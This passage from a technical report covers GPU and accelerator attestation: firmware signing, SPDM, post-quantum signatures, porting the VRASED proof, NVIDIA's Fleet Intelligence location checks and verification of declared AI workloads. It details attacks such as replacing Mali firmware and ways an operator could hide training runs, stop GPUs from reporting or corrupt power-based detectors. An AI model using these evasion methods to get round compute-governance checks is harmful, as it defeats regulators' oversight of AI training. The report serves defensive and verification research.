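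The report does not cover the workload (the programs, model weights and data that the customer loads later), so it can't show whether a GPU is training a model or serving one. The hashes also appear to be taken at start-up, as in the basic TPM scheme, so malware that took over a management processor afterwards would probably not change them.

Matching hashes show that the firmware is the approved version, but not that it is free of flaws. Gu and colleagues found that when confidential computing is switched on, the driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of their commands but not the pointers that control the queue. An attacker on the host could alter the pointers so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands. The researchers also read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space from the host. Only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error code, but NVIDIA has not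 explained what these registers do or why they must stay visible.

### Mali GPUs: firmware without a signature check

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, lack even the signature checks at the start of NVIDIA's chain. A microcontroller inside the GPU schedules work and can access protected memory. The operating system's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary folder. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an attack called MOLE that exploits this. An attacker who controls the operating system can replace the firmware and then copy out protected data at more than 40 MB a second or change an AI model's results without any outward sign.

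Hasan's remedy, FAARM, has the CPU's most privileged software load the firmware. This software checks the manufacturer's signature and the version number, writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and locks it there. Checking the signature took 1.34 ms on average.

As written, the design would reject the current firmware the next time the device started, because it accepts only firmware with a higher version number than the last one accepted. It also hashes the firmware before copying it, an order the H100 avoids. Another CPU core could change the file between the two steps unless the driver has already lost access to it.

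FAARM blocked every attack in Hasan's tests, but the tests ran in a software emulation with no Mali GPU, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform on real hardware. FAARM only checks firmware locally, despite the word "attestation" in its full name. Hasan leaves remote attestation to future work.

### SPDM, the standard for device attestation

The H100's driver and the GSP communicate using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. It is also an international standard, which ISO and IEC published in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). A full exchange, as de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, describe it, works as follows:

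1. The two sides agree on a version, a set of features and the algorithms to use.
2. The verifier fetches the device's certificates, unless it already has them from an earlier exchange.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with a record of the messages so far.
4. The verifier requests the device's measurements and checks the signature on them.
5. The two sides exchange temporary public keys and set up an encrypted session.

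De Freitas and colleagues built a prototype in which a computer's start-up firmware runs these checks on every PCIe and USB device. In emulation, the firmware executed 13% more instructions and took 8% more processor cycles on average.

SPDM also has a mode that uses a pre-shared key instead of certificates. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists symmetric key exchange among the features introduced in version 1.1. The two sides exchange random values, derive session keys from these and the shared key, and confirm the result with HMACs. The device can include a hash of its measurements in its response, so the standard already supports a form of shared-key attestation.

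The H100 uses shared keys once a session is running. Its driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from one negotiated secret, including three HMAC keys for commands to SEC2. To erase freed memory, for example, the driver computes an HMAC over the erase commands, and SEC2 checks it before carrying them out. These keys are temporary, and the GPU does not use them to sign its attestation report.

### Quantum computers as a reason to share a key

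A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to recover a private key from its public key, which would break the signatures in common use today. It would weaken a MAC much less. Grover's algorithm can search N possible keys in about √N steps, so finding a 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps, which is far out of reach. This difference is the main technical argument for using shared keys on chips that can easily compute signatures.

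The urgency of the threat depends on how people use the report. A verifier that checks a report on arrival only needs the signature to be secure on that day. Reports kept for years as evidence need longer protection, since anyone who later recovered the private key could forge reports that appear to be old. Chips can also stay in use after their cryptography is no longer secure, and a boot ROM that can check only today's signatures can't be updated to check new ones.

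Post-quantum signatures are the alternative. They rest on problems that cryptographers believe quantum computers cannot solve efficiently, and anyone with the public key can still check them. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) gives the signature sizes below.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature or tag (bytes) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC with SHA-256 | None | 32 | The verifier can forge tags |
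| ML-DSA | 1,312–2,592 | 2,420–4,627 | Needs careful protection against side channels |
| FN-DSA | 897–1,793 | 666–1,280 | Needs precise floating-point hardware |
| SLH-DSA | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 | Slow |
| XMSS and LMS | 32–64 | 2,500–12,000 | The signer must never reuse a one-time key |

These sizes are a serious problem for a microcontroller but hardly matter for an accelerator. An MSP430 with 4 KB of working memory could not hold the largest ML-DSA signature. If the H100's five certificates and its report all used the largest version of ML-DSA, the keys and signatures would total about 41 KB, and the GPU has 80 GB of memory.

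ML-DSA and FN-DSA rely on lattice problems, which cryptographers have studied less than hash functions. A designer who distrusts lattices can still avoid a shared key by using SLH-DSA, XMSS or LMS, whose security depends only on hash functions, much like that of HMAC.

The standards are ready for post-quantum signatures, but hardware will take longer. Version 1.4 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is the first to support post-quantum methods for both authentication and key exchange, according to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*. StorageNewsletter reported that when DMTF released version 1.4, Intel described post-quantum resilience as a goal for its platforms "in the coming years".

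The quantum threat is therefore a weak reason to prefer shared keys on new accelerators, but a better reason to add one as a backup in case someone breaks a newer signature scheme or finds a flaw in its code. A draft by Selander and Preuß Mattsson (2025) for EDHOC, a key-exchange protocol for small devices, similarly covers both signatures and pre-shared keys in a post-quantum setting.

### Where a shared key could replace a public key

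An accelerator uses public-key cryptography to sign reports, check firmware and set up sessions. A shared key suits some of these jobs much better than others.

**Signing reports** is the easiest to replace. The GPU could compute an HMAC over the challenge and its 64 records, using a separate key for each verifier. It could derive these keys from its fused secret:

k_V = HMAC(s, V)

where V identifies the verifier. Each verifier would need to receive its key once, through a channel that is itself safe from quantum computers. Otherwise, someone could record the transfer now and recover the key later. This might suit a regulator that monitors the same chips for years, as long as it does not need to convince anyone else. It would be awkward for cloud customers, who may rent a GPU for only an hour.

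Checking firmware is the hardest part to do with a shared secret key, because the key that checks an authentication tag can also create one. If every GPU had the same key, an attacker who extracted it from one could approve malicious firmware for all of them. If each GPU had a different key, NVIDIA would have to compute and deliver a separate tag for every chip with each release.

Hash-based signatures are a better fit for secure boot. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend them for this use, partly because the manufacturer signs the firmware and can track used one-time keys on its own systems. Protecting only the attestation reports would not be enough, because an attacker who could forge a firmware signature might run their own code on the processor that holds the attestation key.

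SPDM can **set up sessions** with a pre-shared key. This would work for two parts that stay together, such as a GPU and the controller that manages its server. A newly created virtual machine has no such key, so someone would have to deliver one first. If a pre-shared key leaked, anyone who had recorded earlier sessions could decrypt them. Sessions based on today's public keys have a similar weakness, because an attacker can record them now and decrypt them once quantum computers are powerful enough. SPDM 1.4 addresses this quantum weakness with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key.

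### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Less than a year earlier, it had described the tool as "opt-in". The requirement is meant to combat smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US export control agency. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start or which chips it will cover.

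NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to check a GPU's identity and firmware. According to NVIDIA, a program on the host collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the company's verification service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence attests only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors the older Hopper generation but does not attest it, even though Hopper's H100 can attest itself for confidential computing. According to NVIDIA's installation guide, attestation in the tool is also limited to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode.

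A signed firmware report does not show where the chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the location-tracking tool uses server data and communication delays. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes location groups that the operator assigns, but it does not describe any independent check of them.

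Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within t milliseconds of the challenge must come from within about 100t km. This limits the distance to whichever machine replied. A server at an approved site could answer for a GPU elsewhere, unless the reply had to include a signature or MAC that only that GPU could compute for a fresh challenge. Each millisecond of uncertainty in the GPU's computing time would add 100 km to the possible distance. A MAC is quicker to compute than a signature, so a shared key might have a practical advantage.

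The operator also controls the program that collects the evidence. NVIDIA's *Usage* page lists the commands for stopping it and for removing a machine from the service. An operator cannot forge a passing result without the GPU's key, but can stop a diverted GPU from reporting. NVIDIA and the export-control agency would therefore need a list of the GPUs that should be reporting, and would have to investigate any that did not, as an ERASMUS verifier treats a missing record as a sign of infection. According to the abstract of its talk at the CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA is also working on attestation that bypasses the host's software, which would make it harder for an operator to interfere.

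## Whether the VRASED proof holds for accelerator firmware

NVIDIA's published outline does not show whether other software on the H100 can reach the secret behind its attestation key. A proof like VRASED's would answer that question, but nobody appears to have ported VRASED to an accelerator. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues suggest porting it only to other microcontrollers next. They say a port requires writing new axioms from the chip's specifications, then adapting the temporal rules and the monitor to fit them.

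Little of the VRASED proof would hold for a whole data-centre GPU, because the axioms would be so different. A management processor inside the GPU is a much better candidate for the proof.

### The assumptions one by one

VRASED relies on the simplicity of the MSP430. Its axioms state some of the properties it relies on. The others are that the chip has no caches and no speculative execution (running instructions before the processor knows it needs them).

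| Assumption | MSP430 | Data-centre GPU | Consequence for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program counter | One core | Dozens of management cores, plus the compute cores | Every core that can reach protected memory needs its own rules |
| One visible address bus | The monitor receives the address of every access | Caches, address translation and many routes to memory | Some accesses produce no signal at the monitor |
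| DMA can be switched off | A few peripherals use DMA | Normal work depends on DMA | Measurements would keep ending in resets |
| Code runs in place from ROM | True of the attestation code | True only of boot ROMs | The proof must also cover loading and locking the code |
| Reset clears all registers before software runs | Hardware does this | Many engines hold state, and firmware may do some of the clearing | The clearing firmware becomes trusted code |
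| No caches or speculation | True | False | Old data and new timing leaks become possible |
| Trusted compiler for one small program | 4.5 KB of attestation code | Many programs, mostly closed | Manageable only if the attestation code stays small |

RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) reports that a typical NVIDIA chip has 10 to 40 management cores. Connecting VRASED's monitor to only one of them would leave the key exposed to the others. The key-access rule requires a reset only if the program counter is outside the attestation code. If the monitor is connected to core 1, and malware on core 2 reads the key while core 1 is running the attestation code, no reset occurs and the malware gets the key. To prevent this, the monitor would have to pair each memory access with the program counter of the core that made it.

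A single core can also violate axiom A1, which assumes that only one instruction is executing at a time. NVIDIA's first RISC-V core can start two instructions at once and run them out of order. Even OpenMSP430 needed a buffer because its program counter advances slightly early. An out-of-order core would have to carry each instruction's address with its memory accesses.

VRASED's proof also depends on a formula about memory. Cell *i* can change only if the processor writes to it or DMA accesses it:

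Modify_Mem(i) → (Wen ∧ Daddr = i) ∨ (DMAen ∧ DMAaddr = i)

On the H100, the right-hand side would need many more terms. Gu and colleagues describe eight logical copy engines that move data in and out of GPU memory, and the GSP also makes DMA transfers. Outside confidential-computing mode, the host's administrators can write to GPU memory directly. If the formula left out one of these routes, a proof tool would still accept the proof, but malware could use that route to change memory during a measurement. Outsiders cannot confirm that a list of routes is complete, because NVIDIA's hardware specifications are closed.

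A cache keeps copies of recently used data close to the core, so a repeated read may never reach the memory bus. If the attestation code left the key in a cache, other software might read it there without producing the address signal that the monitor checks.

A cache can also make the measurement wrong. In the toy device, the correct contents are 12, 7, 30 and 5. Suppose the core has cached the 30 when another engine overwrites that cell in memory with 47, which is part of the malware. Unless the hardware updates the cache, the attestation code reads the old 30 and returns 41, and the verifier accepts the device. A port would have to keep the key out of the cache and make the attestation code read directly from memory.

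Although a microcontroller can pause DMA for a second, an NVIDIA GPU needs DMA to start. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes NVIDIA's older management core, which uses a small DMA engine to load its program from the host's memory. Attestation code loaded this way would be in writable memory. It could be stored in the boot ROM instead, but then nobody could fix a bug in it after manufacture.

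In VRASED, a reset only has to clear the registers, but the H100 has far more to clear. According to Gu and colleagues, SEC2 can trigger a soft reset that deletes the session keys and wipes memory before the host can access it. If SEC2's firmware does part of this clearing, a proof would have to cover that firmware too.

The compiler assumption is the easiest to carry over, since attestation code for a management core could be as small as VRASED's. The compiler might even need less trust, because CompCert, a verified compiler, supports RISC-V.

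### How long a measurement would take

VRASED's software needs about 879 cycles per byte. CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, publishes cycle counts for the HMAC unit in Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips. The unit processes 128 KB in 207,979 cycles (about 1.59 per byte) when other hardware supplies the data, and in 1,264,314 cycles (about 9.6 per byte) when a processor core supplies it.

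The times below are extrapolated from published speeds, not measured on a GPU. Each time is the number of bytes multiplied by the cycles per byte and divided by the clock speed, with 1 MB taken as a million bytes. The 4 MB is an assumed size for a management processor's firmware.

| Method | Cycles per byte | 4 MB at 1 GHz | 80 GB at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRASED's software | 879 | 3.5 s | 9.8 hours |
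| HYDRA's software | 49 | 0.2 s | 33 minutes |
| Caliptra's HMAC unit, supplied by a core | 9.6 | 39 ms | 6.4 minutes |
| Caliptra's HMAC unit, supplied by hardware | 1.59 | 6.3 ms | 63 s |

The 9.8 hours reflect the MSP430 more than GPUs, because a 16-bit processor is slow at a hash designed for 32-bit arithmetic. HYDRA's rate on an Arm processor is a fairer guide to software speed. The hardware figures are somewhat optimistic, since CHIPS Alliance gives them for a 400 MHz clock. At that speed, measuring 80 GB would take over five minutes. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites an accelerator with 256 GB of memory, which would take more than three minutes to measure even at 2 GHz.

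Hashing each block requires the result from the previous one, so adding HMAC units would not speed up a single HMAC. To use several units, the chip would have to divide its memory into parts, measure them in parallel and combine the tags. Eight units could cover 80 GB in about 8 seconds at 2 GHz, if memory could supply the data fast enough. But the combined tag would differ from the one in VRASED's definition of soundness, so the designers would have to change both the definition and its proof.

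Hashing in hardware would also lose one of the strongest parts of VRASED's proof. The correctness proof for HACL∗ covers C code, which a hardware unit would replace, so someone would have to verify the circuit and whatever supplies its data.

### Atomic execution in a training cluster

VRASED allows no interrupts and no DMA during a measurement. If the measurement covered a GPU's main memory, nearly all useful work on the chip would have to stop.

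In synchronised training, each GPU processes part of the data, exchanges results with the others and waits for them before starting the next step, so a pause on one GPU soon stops all of them. Suppose a job runs on 10,000 GPUs, each of which needs a 63-second measurement once a day. If the verifier measured them one after another, the job would need over seven days of pauses for every day of training. Measuring them all at once would pause the job for 63 seconds, or 0.07% of the day. At the speed of VRASED's software, even simultaneous measurement would take 41% of the day.

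The GPUs would have to start measuring when none of them needed data from another, such as just after the job had saved its progress. Malware could learn this schedule and prepare for it.

Under VRASED's DMA rule, the chip would reset if data arrived from another GPU during the measurement. A sensor can restart in moments, but a training job would probably have to go back to its last saved state on every GPU. VRASED's monitor can only reset the chip, so an accelerator would need hardware that holds the transfer back until the measurement ends.

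Measuring only the management firmware avoids most of these problems. Ten thousand measurements at 6.3 ms each would take about a minute, even if run one after another. The compute cores could probably keep working during them, unless they needed the management processor.

### The management processor as a target

Of the H100's three management processors, the FSP looks the most suitable. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as a dedicated security processor that starts from its own ROM as soon as the GPU has power, so it does not rely on another GPU engine to load it correctly.

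The GSP is a worse fit for the VRASED proof. RISC-V International reports that the GSP has full access to the GPU. Some versions can also run several instruction streams at once, each with its own program counter. NVIDIA's management cores use a separation kernel, a small program that keeps other programs on the same core apart. For the GSP, *HYDRA*'s approach of trusting a verified kernel would probably work better than a monitor built around one fixed program. *PARseL* (2023), which works towards a verified root of trust, is also based on *HYDRA*'s kernel, seL4.

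Little is public about the FSP's internals. The Linux kernel documentation describes Falcon cores that have separate memories for instructions and data, and a circuit, the IO-PMP, that restricts DMA. It covers chips up to Ampere, the generation before Hopper, but most of it should apply to later designs too.

#### New rules

If the FSP has a similar layout, a port could replace VRASED's ban on all DMA with a narrower rule. For every DMA engine *j* that can reach the core's memory, the rule might be:

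G: { (PC ∈ CR) ∧ DMAen_j ∧ (DMAaddr_j ∈ AR ∪ MR) → reset }

AR ∪ MR is the attested memory plus the region that holds the challenge and the tag. DMA could then continue elsewhere on the chip while the core measured its own memory. VRASED's rules barring DMA from the key and the reserved memory would still apply, with a copy of the rules for each engine.

Attestation code in writable memory would need another rule:

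G: { locked ∧ Write(CR) → reset }

Write(CR) is true when any core or DMA engine writes to the attestation code. The signal *locked* becomes 1 after the boot ROM has copied the code into memory but before it checks the signature, and stays at 1 until the next reset. If the boot ROM checked the signature first, another engine could change the code between the check and the lock.

These two rules are only a sketch. A port would need a new proof that the full set of rules and the axioms for the new core together imply soundness.

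#### Messages from the driver

VRASED's standard attestation code takes only a 32-byte challenge from outside. The FSP has to handle more complicated messages from the driver, which an attacker may control.

For example, the FSP starts the GSP's first program in response to a message that includes the public key for checking the program's signature. An attacker who chose the key could sign a malicious program and pass the check. The FSP must confirm that the key belongs to NVIDIA, presumably by comparing it with a value stored in the chip. A proof would have to cover this comparison, the signature check, and messages that read or change the GPU's settings, including confidential-computing mode.

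#### Engines that load each other

On Ampere GPUs, SEC2 checks and starts the GSP's main firmware. The GSP then briefly runs a more privileged program, which loads SEC2's operating system, before returning to its main firmware. A proof about either engine would therefore need facts about the other.

Hopper's chain is simpler because it starts with the FSP. Public accounts of the newer Blackwell generation differ. The Linux kernel documentation describes a boot process without SEC2, but Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP. Both may be right, since the chip could support more than one boot sequence, in which case a proof would have to cover all of them.

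Existing methods can handle parts of this problem. *PA-Boot* (2022) gives a machine-checked proof of an authentication protocol for computers that boot with several processors. It also describes earlier work that proved the boot code in Amazon's data centres is memory-safe and used a model checker to rule out time-of-check attacks on firmware loading.

#### The size of the model

VRASED's model contained only the monitor, which kept the automatic search short. In *A Formally Verified Secure Caching Mechanism on TrustZone-enabled Microcontrollers*, Bramante, Busi and colleagues (2026) found that the search gets harder when a model has to include caching and DMA. They checked Umbra, which stores protected programs encrypted and decrypts them in blocks as a microcontroller needs them.

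The model checker found two attacks, and the researchers confirmed both on the real system. In one, an attacker uses a brief handover between DMA transfers to insert an old block. In the other, delays reveal which block a program has requested. After the researchers added a security monitor to the model, checks for the two attacks took 22 and 31 seconds.

Bramante and colleagues kept the search manageable by allowing only a small number of blocks, simplifying the DMA controller and treating each HMAC as a single step. Treating the HMAC this way would be dangerous in a port of VRASED, because malware that moves during a measurement does so partway through the HMAC. Checking such a model could never reveal the attack.

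### Existing proofs for NVIDIA firmware and open designs

NVIDIA already uses formal methods on some of its firmware. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* describes how, in late 2018, NVIDIA tried SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove properties of code. A small team converted nearly all of two programs from C to SPARK in three months. One of the programs was the root of trust for several other security processors. NVIDIA later used SPARK for boot ROMs, checks on the GPU's firmware image and parts of an isolation kernel.

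Most of these proofs rule out run-time errors, such as writing past the end of an array. Some also show that the code matches its specification. AdaCore sells the tools, so its account is also marketing, although the engineers it quotes are frank about their early failures. AdaCore's later article *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) says that the proofs cover selected modules and that NVIDIA relies on tests where it calls code in other languages.

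The proofs do not appear to be public, and showing that a program has no run-time errors is a much weaker result than VRASED's theorem. Such a program could still copy the attestation key to memory that other software can read.

Outsiders can more easily examine open designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan. These are roots of trust, the components that a machine's secure boot and attestation depend on. Neither seems to have a published end-to-end proof like VRASED's, although engineers may have proved properties of individual blocks.

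Caliptra is more relevant to accelerators. CHIPS Alliance says it is for data-centre chips such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI accelerators). Caliptra's partners are Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Much of the public evidence for its security comes from reviews and tests. NCC Group (2023) audited the design, looking among other things for ways to bypass its firmware checks and for secrets left in memory after use. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification* describes automated tests of Caliptra's processor core.

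OpenTitan's hardware is closer in scale to VRASED's. *TitanCFI* (2024) describes OpenTitan as having a small 32-bit RISC-V core, Ibex, with 128 KB of working memory, cryptographic hardware and a mailbox for messages from the main processor. At the speed of Caliptra's HMAC unit, measuring all 128 KB would take about half a millisecond.

A proof about a relative of this core could replace part of what VRASED's axioms assume about the processor. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) announced formal verification of a Microsoft-designed version of Ibex with extra memory protection. IoT Insider's *lowRISC announces formal verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* explains that a correct core matches a formal description of what each instruction does. A port would still need to link each instruction to the signals that the monitor receives, and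 the proof does not cover the rest of an OpenTitan chip.

Recent bug reports suggest that ordinary reviews have missed many bugs. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search three open projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown bugs as relevant to security. Some of these are missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker has some further ability, such as physical access, so 64 is not the number of working attacks.

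The researchers also studied 34 bugs that developers had already fixed in Caliptra's core firmware. Fifteen involved missing authorisation, faulty authentication or signature checks, or data that could change between a check and its use. Proving memory safety would not rule out bugs like these. A useful proof for a management processor would have to specify who may issue each command and show that the firmware enforces this.

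Another option is to remove all software from the trusted part. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) reports a complete formal verification of a design that trusts only a small hardware component. The proof covers direct leaks and digital side channels for all possible programs. An attestation block built this way would be easier to verify, but, as with Sancus, nobody could patch the hardware.

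### What a proof would leave open

If NVIDIA proved a version of VRASED's theorem for the FSP, a valid tag would show what was in the FSP's attested memory when the measurement began, provided nobody had physically attacked the chip. If the FSP also measured the GSP's first program before starting it, the verifier would know which program had started.

The verifier would not know whether malware had taken over the GSP afterwards, and the GSP can reach the rest of the GPU. The FSP could measure the GSP's memory again later, but the proof would have to cover every core and DMA engine that can write to that memory. The GSP's main firmware is probably much larger than 4 MB because it manages the whole GPU.

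Outsiders would also need the design files to check the proof. An open block such as Caliptra would solve this only in part, because its security inside a GPU would still depend on how the manufacturer connected it to closed hardware.

Guo and colleagues point out that accelerators still rely on host drivers to manage memory and start work. The FSP could correctly report that all the GPU's firmware was approved while a compromised driver gave the GPU the wrong program to run.

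## From firmware to workloads

Approved firmware starts whatever program the driver sends it, so a firmware report contains no information about the workload. But rules on AI development mostly concern the workload, such as how much computation a training run used or whether a model passed its safety tests before release.

### What a workload claim has to cover

Suppose an operator claims that 10,000 GPUs spent a month serving a particular model and did nothing else. The claim has five parts, and a MAC over a GPU's memory supports some of them better than others.

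| Part of the claim | What a MAC over memory can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program was in memory | Whether the GPU ran it, and what else ran |
| Model weights | The weights of a served model match a known hash | In training, the weights change at every step |
| Data | The items in memory at that moment | Everything that came and went |
| Amount of computation | Nothing, without a protected counter | How long the GPU worked, and on what |
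| Chips taking part | Nothing about other chips | Which chips exchanged data |

Extra hardware could help verify the amount of computation. RATA records the time of the last memory change in a field that software cannot write to, and a GPU could count its operations in a similar field. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and network traffic. But these counters are meant for debugging and firmware interfaces can access them, so they are weak evidence if an operator is determined to cheat.

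Model weights also raise a secrecy problem. A VRASED verifier would need a full copy of them, as it does of firmware, and few AI companies would hand one over. ERASMUS's method would let the operator disclose just a hash instead, but the verifier would then know only that the weights had not changed, not what the model could do.

### Hidden training on approved firmware

Suppose an 80 GB GPU serves a model whose weights take up 16 GB. Most of the other 64 GB holds intermediate results from users' conversations. The operator declares this job, then starts a second process that trains another model in 20 GB of the remaining memory and uses a quarter of the GPU's time.

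The firmware report stays the same. A MAC over the serving program and its weights also matches, even in the middle of a training step, because the program and weights are still in memory. Measuring the other 64 GB would not help, because the verifier has no reference values for users' conversations and so could not match the hash from an honest GPU either.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no secret in the chip. The verifier clamps a probe to the GPU's power supply, records the current during the declared work in advance, and raises an alarm if the current later differs from that recording. On one NVIDIA H200, using a small model of 168 million parameters, the method caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

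The advance recordings serve as reference values, and an operator can corrupt them by training while the verifier records. When training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training in one test where training and inference ran together. The monitor also raised no extra alarms that might have revealed the corruption. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

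### Workload certificates

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that AI chips keep authenticated records of their own work. Secure boot would ensure that each chip runs approved system software, and the process would go as follows:

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where the weights and data will be.
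2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data.
3. The chip signs a certificate that links the result to the code, weights and data behind it.

Nobody has solved the second step for an operator who disguises the work. The software can't rely on a cluster's inputs being its training data or its outputs being what they appear to be. An operator could, for example, encode trained weights in harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

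#### Undeclared work

An operator could also delete a certificate or never create one. Baker and colleagues suggest four remedies, which a verifier could combine:

- The chip keeps a protected count of its certificates and reports the count in answer to a fresh challenge.
- The chip keeps the certificates in memory and proves that it has had power continuously.
- Each certificate states how many GPU-hours the job took, and the verifier compares the sum with the total available.
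- The chip slows down unless it regularly receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

In the example, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If every GPU spends a quarter of its time on hidden training, accurate certificates for the serving job cover only 5.4 million. The operator has to explain the missing 1.8 million, perhaps by claiming that the GPUs were idle or by overstating the work serving required.

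All of this fails if the operator can replace the system software between checks. One proposed safeguard is a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

#### Using a shared key

A chip could authenticate its certificates with an HMAC instead of a signature, but the verifier would share the key and could forge them. The system software that analyses whole workloads would be far larger than VRASED's attestation code and could not protect the key well enough, so a small separate component should hold it. Even then, the HMAC would show only that the system software had submitted the certificate, not that its analysis was right.

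### How thousands of chips could authenticate one another

Baker and colleagues describe two attacks that mix compliant and altered chips in a cluster. Altered chips could exchange data without logging it, or an altered CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU. As a defence, each compliant chip could require the others to present a certificate signed by the verifier. Alternatively, the main CPU could list every chip in the workload certificate, which would reveal additions and omissions. Encryption or repeated challenges would then confirm that the same chips stayed connected.

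The verifier's signature works here because every chip can check it with the same public key. If the verifier used one MAC for all of them, any chip able to check it could also forge it. For 10,000 chips, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Long-term secret keys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole cluster | 1 | Anyone who extracts it can impersonate every chip |
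| A key for every pair of chips | 49,995,000 | Each chip stores 9,999 keys, and each new chip needs a key for every other |
| A server that shares a key with each chip | 10,000 | The server can impersonate any chip |
| A certified key pair in each chip | 10,000 | The chips need public-key cryptography |

Although the total is large, giving every pair its own 32-byte key would require each chip to store only about 320 KB, and a chip would need keys only for the chips it exchanges data with. Replacing a failed chip would still mean updating all the chips that shared a key with it.

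A key server is the most practical option that uses only shared keys. When two chips connect, the server sends both a temporary key, encrypting each chip's copy with the key it shares with that chip. But whoever runs the server could read or alter the traffic of the whole training run, so an operator would be unlikely to accept a server run by a rival state.

On accelerators, it makes more sense to use public keys once, when a chip joins, and MACs with temporary keys for the traffic afterwards. The H100 already secures its connection to the driver in much the same way.

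### SAGE: timing the GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) attests code on an NVIDIA A100 without storing a secret in the GPU. It adapts the timing method that Pioneer uses on ordinary processors. Its verifier avoids variable network delays by running on the same machine as the GPU, inside an SGX enclave on the CPU.

1. The enclave loads a verification function into the GPU and sends a random challenge to each of its 108 multiprocessors.
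2. The function computes a checksum over its own code, in an order that depends on the challenge, while keeping the whole GPU busy.
3. The enclave accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives in time.
4. The two sides use the checksum as a short-lived secret to authenticate a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method of agreeing on a key over an open channel.
5. The function hashes the user's program together with a random number from the enclave. If the hash is right, the function calls the program directly, so that no other program can start in between.

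In the fastest version, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the enclave rejected any run over 0.4964 seconds. Adding a single do-nothing instruction to the loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, above that limit.

That version lacked self-modifying code, SAGE's defence against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the function while computing the checksum over the original. With this defence, the function used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, leaving room for an attacker's instructions. Another version restored full use, but an Intel CPU then needed 39 minutes to check one answer. Ivanov and colleagues also call an 8.2% chance of never reading a given memory location "negligible". Their description of SAGE as "already practical today" is too generous.

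SAGE already uses a shared key. After the exchange in step 4, a MAC can protect the commands and data sent to the GPU. The key is new each time, so nobody has to install it at a factory, and a stolen key soon becomes useless. But only the enclave shares it with the GPU. A remote regulator would have to trust the enclave's attestation and a GPU driver that runs outside the enclave.

While the verified program runs, SAGE keeps control of the GPU's unused threads, which should prevent the hidden training process in the example from starting. The operator could still train before or after the program, or on another GPU.

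Timing tests also work poorly in a large cluster, because a faster GPU could compute the checksum for the one under test. The threshold leaves about 2.3 ms to spare, and machines in one data centre can usually exchange messages in much less. Ivanov and colleagues suggest making that margin smaller than the network delay and, for GPUs in the same machine, attesting the fastest first. Either remedy would be hard to apply to thousands of closely linked GPUs.

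### WarpGuard: following the program across CPU and GPU

SAGE checks a program before it starts, but a memory bug can still send correct code down the wrong path, as on a microcontroller. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, extended control-flow attestation to programs that run partly on a CPU and partly on a GPU. The CPU launches each GPU program, called a kernel, and an attacker has five ways to interfere:

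- diverting the CPU program from its intended path
- diverting a kernel from its intended path
- altering a kernel before launch
- launching a different approved kernel
- changing the number or grouping of a kernel's threads

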